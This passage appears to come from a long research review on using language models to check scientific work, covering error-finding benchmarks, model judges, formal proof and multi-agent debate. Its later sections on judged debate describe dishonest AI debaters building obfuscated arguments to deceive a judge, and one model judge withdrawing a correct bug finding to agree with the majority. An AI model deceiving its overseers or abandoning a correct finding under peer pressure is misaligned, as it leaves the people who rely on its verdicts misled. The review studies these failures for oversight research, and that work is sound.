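| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
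| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

With the one-sentence prompt, the three models differed by about 50 percentage points in both fields. A pilot of cross-checking with that prompt would therefore have led to very different conclusions depending on whether the checker was Gemini or GPT-5.5. The long instructions narrowed the gap, mostly by helping the weaker models. Two small open-weight models trained to review papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field, although one had trained on about 79,000 human reviews.

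In astrophysics, Skepthical found significantly more errors than GPT-5.5 did with the long instructions. In machine learning it found slightly fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of its lead in astrophysics came from citation errors, because it was the only system that had to open the cited papers. Its overall lead depended on GPT-5.5's prompt. With the 471-word version, which mostly just named the four kinds of error and gave brief examples, GPT-5.5 came within 1.7 points of Skepthical but also raised many more false alarms.

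Tools helped only when the instructions told the model how to use them. With the long instructions, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers. Its detection rate was 12 percentage points higher for numerical errors and 16 points higher for mathematical errors than the same model's rate in a single call. With the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than the model did in a single call.

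Skepthical most often missed citation and numerical errors because it had never selected the statement for checking. It examines at most ten cited statements in a first pass and three more in a second. The mathematics module also contributed less than its design might suggest. Of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical found in astrophysics, only 7 appeared in that module's report, and most of the rest came from models that had simply read the paper. (A Claude model traced the errors to the modules, so these counts are approximate.)

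Different reviewers often found different errors. For Skepthical and Claude Code with the long instructions, the correlation between the errors they found was 0.27 in astrophysics and close to zero for citations and numbers. At a correlation of 0.27, the two together would find about 83% of the errors, compared with 71% for Skepthical alone. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also found limited overlap in a separate set of planted errors. It ran one reviewing system with Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.5 and with a group of cheaper models. Of the errors that at least one setup found, all three found only about 32%.

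These results don't show that using models from several developers made the reviewers independent. Skepthical and Claude Code both rely partly on Claude Opus 4.7, but they read different material and use different tools. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper, compared with an average of $0.55 for a single model with the long instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test whether several reviews by one company's models would have done as well for the same money.

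### Models as authors and judges of the test

Language models took part in almost every stage of this experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in the astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted those in the machine learning papers. Software confirmed that each edit changed the intended passage and that the paper still compiled, but it did not confirm that the edit had introduced an error.

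The model that plants the errors can also affect how hard they are to find. *FLAWS* (2025), an earlier benchmark, therefore estimates the difficulty of each set of planted errors separately from the skill of the model looking for them. Gemini did not obviously benefit from having planted the machine learning errors. With the long instructions, the share of errors it found was 14 points higher in machine learning than in astrophysics, compared with 19 to 20 points higher for Claude and GPT-5.5.

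A panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided which errors each review had found. The judges had a description of every planted error, so they mainly had to look for a match. All three agreed 93.5% of the time in the first round. Zubeldia and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on reviews from its own company's models with the other judges' verdicts on the same reviews, and found no sign of favouritism. But that comparison can't detect leniency that all three judges share.

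The only human check suggests that the panel may be too lenient. One of the researchers scored the reviews of a single astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error that the researcher thought it had missed, so the panel counted 46 detections and the researcher 41. If the other papers followed the same pattern, the detection rates in the table would be about a tenth too high, but one paper and one annotator are too little evidence to establish that. The size of Skepthical's lead also depends on the panel. Without the Google judge, and with tied votes counted as misses, its astrophysics lead over GPT-5.5 with the long instructions shrinks from 9.3 points to 2.6.

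The false-alarm rates are less certain, because no human checked them. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the judges found only three of them clearly wrong. The others included real problems, some of them minor, and criticisms that the judges couldn't settle. The judges' verdicts on general criticisms correlated with one another at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for planted errors.

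The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge whether mathematical criticisms were correct, including those Skepthical had raised. If the module made the same mistake both times, a false criticism would count as correct. By this measure, mathematical criticisms were the least reliable kind. Across the frontier systems, 30% of them were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

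Planted errors also differ from most mistakes that researchers make. The edit usually changes one passage and leaves the correct version elsewhere in the paper, so a checker can find the error by noticing the contradiction. A researcher who starts from a wrong assumption may carry it through the derivation, the results and the abstract, leaving a paper that is wrong but consistent. In *SciReview*, domain experts plant the errors instead, under rules that exclude trivial lookup mistakes and anything that breaks the text's coherence. This should make the errors more like natural ones. But the benchmark also uses frontier models to filter the errors by difficulty, so scores partly depend on which errors passed the filter.

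### Errors that authors have admitted

The SPOT benchmark uses real errors rather than planted ones. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, drew them from withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could identify it from the paper alone. The benchmark contains 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields. Authors had corrected 59 of the errors, and the other 32 had led to retractions.

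OpenAI's o3 found 21.1% of the errors, the most of ten models in May 2025. On a slightly different measure, it found 18.4% in one run and 37.8% across four runs combined. If every error had been equally likely to be found in each run, four runs would have found about 56%, so o3 was consistently missing some errors.

The models also missed different kinds of errors. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, an older kind of model also made by OpenAI, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and less than 5% of the errors in equations and proofs. Checking this set of papers with GPT-4.1 as well as o3 would have caught duplicated figures that o3 missed.

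In SPOT, only 6.1% of o3's flags matched a known error. Son and colleagues counted every other flag as wrong because they considered additional real errors very unlikely. Zubeldia and colleagues had each flag on an unaltered paper assessed individually, and for most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were clearly wrong. The studies used different models and papers, but the scoring rules alone could make the same AI reviewer look almost useless in SPOT and highly reliable in the other test. A pilot would need human experts to assess the flags to establish which impression was more accurate.

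Newer models do much better on at least part of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into sections, gives the difficult ones more computing time and has separate agents examine each section with access to the whole paper. A final agent combines their reports and uses Google search to look for invented papers or theorems.

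In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about maps between mathematical spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. A more thorough search with the same model can therefore find more errors without a second developer's model, although Jayaram and colleagues did not compare this with spending the same amount on a different model.

The improvement since 2025 is smaller than a comparison of 21.1% with 55.2% suggests. The 21.1% covers all kinds of errors, including duplicated figures, none of which o3 found, while the 55.2% covers only errors in equations and proofs. Son and colleagues also counted a reported error only if the model gave the right location, whereas Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, and a member of their team checked every grade. SPOT's papers date from 2024 onwards, so a newer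 model may also have seen some of the retraction notices in training.

Jayaram and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for this test, though they explain why it matters. If a model raises ten possible problems per pass and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one, a reader might have to examine about 100 flags to find it. SPOT uses natural errors, so it can include only those that somebody had already noticed. It therefore provides little evidence of how well a checker would find errors that human readers miss.

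### Judging which research is better

A paper without errors can still address an unimportant question or use a poor design. Researchers can't score a checker's assessments of quality against a list of planted errors, so they usually compare those assessments with experts' judgments.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied proposals for AI safety research in *TASTE*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed the proposals for each question, first alone, then in pairs that discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

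Experts often disagreed. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair of researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments the researcher was highly confident in. The final test also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the answer key on these pairs 77% of the time. Because these were unusually clear cases, that figure doesn't measure how often experts agree about research in general.

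The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answer key on 60% of the pairs. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, the lowest at about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

Some of the models' failures would also affect the review of research reports. A model's stated probability that one proposal was better than another changed by up to 25 percentage points when their order was reversed. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues examined written justifications for the judgments and found that directness appeared to drive 42% of them when both proposals answered the same question. A checker that does this could prefer a report that closely follows the request over one that points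 out a flaw in the request.

The answer key reflects quick judgments. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals individually, or six minutes for each, and then discussed them for an hour. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, software can determine whether an entire argument is correct. A human or AI writes the theorem, its definitions and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel isn't a trained model, so it can't share learned errors with the model that wrote the proof, and persuasive wording doesn't affect its result. A model can also generate proofs until one passes. With a fallible checker, repeated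 attempts make a wrong answer more likely to pass, but the kernel rejects every invalid proof unless it has a bug.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had used this method on one of the longest proofs in mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

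A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, because the kernel checks the proof of whatever statement it is given, even if someone translated the theorem wrongly. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a familiar-looking formula may not have its usual meaning. Contradictory assumptions are another danger, because any conclusion follows from them.

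For a classification, some mistranslations are easier to catch than others. If the formal list of groups left one out, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if a definition on the list were too broad and admitted groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker and might still pass. The reader therefore has to check the definitions closely, along with any axioms or unproved steps in the proof, which software can list. This is far less work than checking 15,000 pages. A second AI model could help, but it would be comparing meanings and could misread a definition in the same way as the model that wrote it.

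Most research has no equivalent of the kernel. A proof can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that an instrument worked or that a sample was representative. Ma suggests borrowing a more modest idea from formal mathematics, where teams divide a long theorem into a graph of smaller claims that people can check separately. In other fields, authors would publish a similar graph alongside the paper, linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Human and AI reviewers could then check those links without first reconstructing them from the prose, though they would still have to judge whether the evidence supports each claim.

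## Experiments in which models read each other's answers and revise

Yilun Du and four colleagues described the standard form of mutual-revision debate in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of one model read each other's answers and reasoning, revised their own answers for one or more rounds, and then voted.

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents were asked what feeling a person has when having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, so the majority answer changed from "pleasure" to "laughter" although no agent had introduced a new fact.

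Du's group and others reported that debate outperformed both a single answer and a majority vote, and many variants followed. But debate uses more computation. Three agents that answer once and revise twice make nine model calls, and some of the improvement over a single answer may come from having more answers to choose from. A fairer comparison is with a vote among nine independent answers, which uses the same number of calls.

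### Debate against independent answers

Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods with four models on nine tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They gave each debate about six model calls. No method significantly outperformed a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test. The table shows some of the scores for GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | General knowledge | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
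|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 65.3% | 91.1% | 71.7% |
| One step-by-step answer | 80.7% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| Vote among independent step-by-step answers | 82.1% | 95.7% | 74.0% |
| Debate, following Du's procedure | 74.7% | 94.9% | 75.4% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to debate because the agents following Du's procedure were not told to reason step by step, and adding that instruction improved their debates. On general knowledge questions, the instruction raised a single answer's score by 15 points, twice the gap between the debate and the vote.

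Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, isolated the effect of the exchange by comparing a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote on their revised answers. On average over seven tests, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.9% before the exchange and 73.8% after two rounds of revision, which took three times as many model calls. The average for five copies of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 72.4% to 69.3%.

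With Qwen, debate's whole deficit comes from one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods tied at about 73%. With Llama, the vote was still 2.5 points ahead of the debate when the arithmetic test was excluded. With three copies of GPT-4, a vote and one round of debate differed by at most a point on each of four tests.

Choi and colleagues also found a reason to doubt some of the early gains. When they extracted answers with the software from Du's work, debate scored 75.3% on school mathematics and the vote scored 67.0%. But that software had marked many correct answers as wrong. When they told the models to give their final answers in a fixed format that software could read reliably, the vote came out ahead, with 94.0% to debate's 88.7%.

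Researchers can also compare debate with revision in which agents don't read each other's answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) did this with teams of ten copies of a small model. In one condition, the copies debated for three rounds. In the other, each copy privately revised its own answer for three rounds before the team voted.

| Model and test | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after private revision | Tokens per problem, debate | Tokens per problem, private revision |
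|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral-3-8B, science and logic | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science and logic | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

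Debate scored lower than the private condition in every row, although both of Llama's differences could be due to chance. The two conditions had the same number of rounds, but debate used more than twice as many tokens, mostly because each agent had to read nine others' answers. Matching the number of tokens would have given the private condition more answers, which would probably have raised its scores.

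On mathematics problems, Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' work. At least one agent had the right answer in 53% of the final rounds, but the team chose it in only 20.7%. Qwen agents did better after reading reasoning about unrelated mathematics problems (63.2%) than after reading their peers' work on the same problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, so some agents may have seen only part of an argument. Larger models may also handle long exchanges better.

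### Why revision may leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain such results with a mathematical model of how agents change their beliefs. Each agent keeps a count for each possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer equals that answer's share of the total count. When the agent reads a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's count.

Suppose an agent holds three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one. It therefore believes the right answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6. It then hears one peer, who is right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the agent's belief rises to 4/6; if the peer is wrong, it falls to 3/6. The expected belief is

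0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The belief changes each time, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. More generally, if an agent with s counts and belief p reads answers from n peers who are right with average probability q, its expected belief becomes (sp + nq) / (s + n), which equals p whenever q equals p. If the agents start out alike and all read the same answers, this holds in every round.

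The majority vote can get worse even when the average agent's accuracy stays the same. If five such agents, each right 60% of the time, vote independently, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If each agent first adds all five answers to its counts, the average agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. The same first-round errors now influence all five agents, so their votes lose some of the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

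The theorem makes the strong assumption that agents count answers without judging the reasoning behind them, so a sound argument sways an agent no more than an unsound one. People who favour debate hope that sound arguments will be more persuasive, but the model excludes that possibility. It can therefore explain why debate fails when agents only count answers, but it can't show that real agents do only that. The model also doesn't fit all the data. Over five rounds, the average Qwen agent's accuracy stayed at about 80% in medicine but fell from 49% to 40% in formal logic.

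Using different models doesn't automatically change the theorem's conclusion. Suppose a second agent has four counts for the right answer and one for the wrong one, so its belief is 0.8. After each agent receives the other's answer, the weaker agent's expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.633 and the stronger agent's falls from 0.8 to 0.767, so the average stays at 0.7.

The average changes if one agent revises its belief less readily than the other. If the stronger agent had 16 counts out of 20, its expected belief would fall only to 0.790, and the average would rise to 0.712. If instead the weaker agent had 12 counts out of 20, the average would fall to 0.688. An exchange between different models therefore helps if the stronger model revises its belief less readily.

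Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that informative confidence has a similar effect. Return to the agent with three counts against two, and suppose a peer's answer counts double when the peer is confident. If the peer is confident only when it is right, the expected belief rises to

0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.63.

The expected belief stays at 0.6 if the peer's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, and falls to 0.57 if the peer is confident only when it is wrong. Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so asking them to state their confidence may not help.

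### The best evidence for debate

Zhang and colleagues tested mixed groups by randomly choosing GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B each time an agent answered. Averaged over nine tests, debate scored 76.7% with the mixed group, 74.3% with only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% with only Llama. Mixing the models improved debate, but a single step-by-step answer from GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same tests. Zhang and colleagues did not test a vote among independent answers from both models.

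Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence for debate. They drew ten first answers rather than five, and started the debate from the five that contained the most distinct answers. This raised the chance that at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained the models to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matched how often they were right, and to consider the other agents' confidence when revising.

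With both changes, debate beat a vote on the first answers in all 16 comparisons, which covered two models and eight sets of questions. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 7.1 points and averaged about 2.5. Debate also beat the vote by 1.0 to 6.2 points on two tests that Zhu and colleagues had kept out of the training. With varied starting answers but no training, debate beat the vote in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

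These gains required much more computation, since the full procedure needs ten first answers and 20 revisions, while the vote used five answers. Zhu and colleagues report no vote among 30 answers, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation. The training also rewarded right answers, not just accurate confidence. The results show that debate can beat a small vote when the agents have learned how to use each other's confidence. A pilot that connects two commercial models through ordinary prompts would lack that training.

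### Conformity and ordinary reconsideration

A model may change its answer after reading its peers' answers because it is following them, or just because it had a second try. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

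The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone and 47% after seeing their peers' answers. Hao and colleagues therefore counted a change as conformity only if the copy had kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened with 29% of the answers that copies had kept when alone. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

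Models vary widely in how often they change an answer when they reconsider it alone. On the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. In another test, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when told to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider. An experiment that only compares answers before and after a debate will count some of these changes as effects of the other agents.

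Reading each other's answers did not make the group's vote more accurate than private reconsideration did. A vote on the first answers scored 76.2% over all 4,900 questions. The vote scored 77.35% both after private reconsideration and after a full exchange of reasoning, though the exchange used 57% more tokens. Compared with private reconsideration, the exchange corrected 107 of the group's answers and made another 107 wrong. Individual copies did improve on the disputed questions, from 42.2% to 45.9%, presumably because many of them joined a majority that was already right.

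Whether conformity helps depends on whether any peer has the right answer. Among the copies that were wrong and stayed wrong when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a correct majority. Hao and colleagues also controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent answered correctly 5.6% of the time with no right peer, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. A single checker that spots a real error may therefore have little influence in a group discussion.

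Plausible reasoning makes a wrong answer more persuasive. In cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87% when the answer came with a specific but mistaken argument. The corresponding rates were 20% and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 23% and 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

Hao and colleagues gave an instruction to think independently to the agents most likely to follow their peers. It reduced both harmful and helpful changes and made no detectable difference to accuracy.

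### One agent with false information

An agent may also bring an error into the group after reading an unreliable source. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a debate. They didn't tell any agent to deceive the others. They compared the debate with a vote among three agents that answered independently, with the same number having read the passage. This baseline is important because two agents that haven't read the passage can outvote the third without any discussion.

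When one agent had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than the independent vote. On moral judgment questions, debate scored 7 to 12 points lower for all three models tested. During debate, the misinformed agent could change the others' answers, whereas the vote overruled it.

When two or three agents had read the passage, debate often beat the vote instead, by up to 24 points, though it helped Llama-3.3 less consistently than the other two models. But when all three had read it, the debates still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't. If a generator and its checker have read the same bad page, discussion may repair some of the damage but can't replace finding a better source.

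The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed with its peers more often and because of when it spoke, though it was no more persuasive than other dissenters. Other agents adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with 0% to 17% when it spoke first.

Becker and colleagues had three agents read a false passage and then vote on an answer. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and it did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a fourth agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy. The study used only false passages that two AI judges had confirmed would point towards a wrong answer, so typical false text would probably do less harm.

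### How revision removes disagreement

Even if a debate leaves accuracy unchanged, it can make errors harder to find. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Yang Shu had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 short programs were correct. Shu determined the right verdicts by running each program on a full set of tests. The models first voted without seeing each other's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every model read the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again.

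Of the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the judges were unanimous on 39.5% before the exchange, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the exchange, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and no judge dissented on any of them.

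In a slightly larger set of 323 programs, 96% of the verdicts that changed in the first round moved towards the majority verdict the judge had just seen. One judge correctly found a bug but then withdrew the finding because "the majority of reviewers" had called the program correct.

Shu repeated the first revision under other conditions to find out what caused the agreement. The table covers 280 programs with usable verdicts in every condition.

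| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78.2% |
| Nothing from other judges, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasoning | 89.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

When judges reconsidered their verdicts without any contact, unanimity rose by 80% as much as it did with contact. They may have drifted towards the more common verdict, since 82% of their first verdicts were "correct", but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Contact with peers still affected how judges changed their verdicts, because when they saw random verdicts, about 90% of their changes followed the random majority. Seeing the reasoning as well as the real verdicts added only 4.3 points.

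The experiment lost more than half of its programs because Shu dropped a program as soon as software couldn't read one judge's verdict on it. The losses were far from random. Of the 277 programs lost in the first revision, 31% had split the judges four to three in the first vote, compared with 4% of those that remained. The first majority was right about only 71% of the lost programs, compared with 92% of the others. The model Doubao-Seed-1.6 contributed to 256 of the losses. Without that model, unanimity rose in almost the same pattern, but still only 298 programs remained.

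The figures therefore describe mostly easy cases, so they can't show how debate would have affected accuracy on the difficult programs. Zhu and colleagues found that debate tended to help more on harder sets of questions. The sudden agreement is probably not limited to code. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics answers, one round of exchange raised unanimity from 74% to 97%, and the number of errors that no judge disputed rose from one to seven.

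The loss of disagreement also weakens later checks. Shu ran each program on a fifth of the tests and let the result replace one judge's vote. With seven votes, changing one can alter the outcome only if the judges have split four to three. This check could correct two of the panel's mistakes before the exchange but none after one round, because almost no close votes remained. Two programs are too few to measure the check's value, but even a much better check would have the same limit if it replaced only one vote.

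### Recording verdicts before the exchange

Anyone who wants to use disagreement to find errors should save each model's verdict before it sees another model's answer or is asked to look again. A second look removed most of the disagreement even when the models hadn't seen each other's answers. The models produce these first verdicts anyway, so saving them takes almost no extra work.

Shu's results also show which disagreements to review first. In the first vote on all 600 programs, the judges split four to three on 98, and the majority was wrong on about 34 of these. That is about twice as many errors as a reviewer would have found in a random sample of 98 programs, which would have contained about 17. The presence of any dissenting vote was a much weaker sign of error. Among the 291 easier programs, the majority was wrong on 9% of those with a dissenting vote and 7% of those without one.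 Most of the majority's errors across the 600 programs were also outside the close votes, so a reviewer would still have to sample the cases on which the models agreed.

Models can still exchange answers after their first verdicts are recorded, and this is most likely to help when the exchange brings in information that some of them lacked. AgentVerse, one of the debate methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, ran the programs its agents had written and showed them the results. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 85.6% on a programming test, compared with 78.0% for a single step-by-step answer. The AI agents in the DeepFact experiment, which had searched separately, also gained from an exchange. But in the multi-role fact-checking experiment, where every model had the same passages, extra roles did not help.

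If people record each model's verdict before and after the exchange, they can count how many errors the exchange corrected and how many right verdicts it overturned. If they keep only the final answer, they can't tell whether a unanimous panel of seven models reached the same conclusion independently or whether three of them initially objected.

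## Experiments in which two models argue before a judge

Judged debate preserves disagreement that could expose an error, because the two models compete and someone else decides. When models instead revise their answers towards each other, that disagreement often disappears. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed judged debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge alone. Two copies of a model answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks as the winner the copy that gave the most true and useful information.

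The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model trained to win should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose any lies. Irving and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test, and expect the answer to depend on the judge and the subject.

### How a short debate could settle a long dispute

Suppose one model, the defender, supports a long report's claim that a safety programme prevented 5,000 accidents at 1,024 factories. Another model, the challenger, disputes the total, and the judge has no time to read every record. The defender must therefore give one total for the first 512 factories and another for the rest, and the two must add up to 5,000. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, and the challenger chooses which to dispute. The defender then splits that half in the same way, and the process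 repeats. After ten splits, one factory remains, and the judge checks its record to see who was right. If all the defender's figures are true, the challenger can't win, because the last figure will match the record.

Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers, and they generalise it with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory that solving them takes. Let H be a judge that can do only quick calculations, and q the question. A single adviser who offers evidence x lets the judge settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x makes the judge accept. An opponent who can reply with y extends this to

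∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

meaning that some statement x convinces the judge whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, debate covers the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take impossibly long.

This result assumes optimal play, meaning that both debaters always find the best move, however much computation that takes. The challenger in the factory example therefore always knows which half contains the error. The result also assumes that the judge gets the last step right and that the record is genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip if the judge never sees the coin.

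"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which a judge program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them.

### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people in which the dishonest side exploited the assumption of optimal play. It built long arguments containing a fatal error, arranged so that neither side could tell where the error was. They call these obfuscated arguments.

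A simple example uses a huge number from cryptography. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but nobody can find its prime factors. A dishonest debater picks some value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. The honest debater's proof that the quick test works may also be long, and the dishonest debater can reply that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, and neither debater can point to a flaw in the other's.

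Barnes and Christiano found that people could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. A model checking a research report could face the same problem. If many other studies contradict the report's conclusion, the checker might have good reason to doubt it but be unable to identify the faulty step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by making the challenger's job easier. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and defends that claim in the next round. If the prover is right about the direction,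 it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error.

Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten claims again, the next error is about 1 point, so the prover gains very little by hiding a flaw.

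The proof that an honest prover will win assumes that the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and that its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion depends on 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each could add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong, so ρ is 100. The protocol can reject such an argument even when it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical steps to a proof checker such as Lean and debating only the less exact claims.

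The protection against a dishonest prover doesn't require stability, but it holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that the human verdict on the last small claim is correct. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists, one that needs not much more computation than the prover. Nobody can actually run the procedure that constructs it, because that procedure needs the right answers. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

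### Debaters who have read what the judge has not

The first experiments with written arguments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to a question about a long story. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), professional writers added counter-arguments. The judges had up to five minutes with the story and short excerpts from it. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly without the arguments and 72.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

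In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about a story they had not read. Nineteen people, mostly from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read the story, and the judges saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed were in the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single "consultant", who defended the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultation. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy did not differ between debate and consultation.

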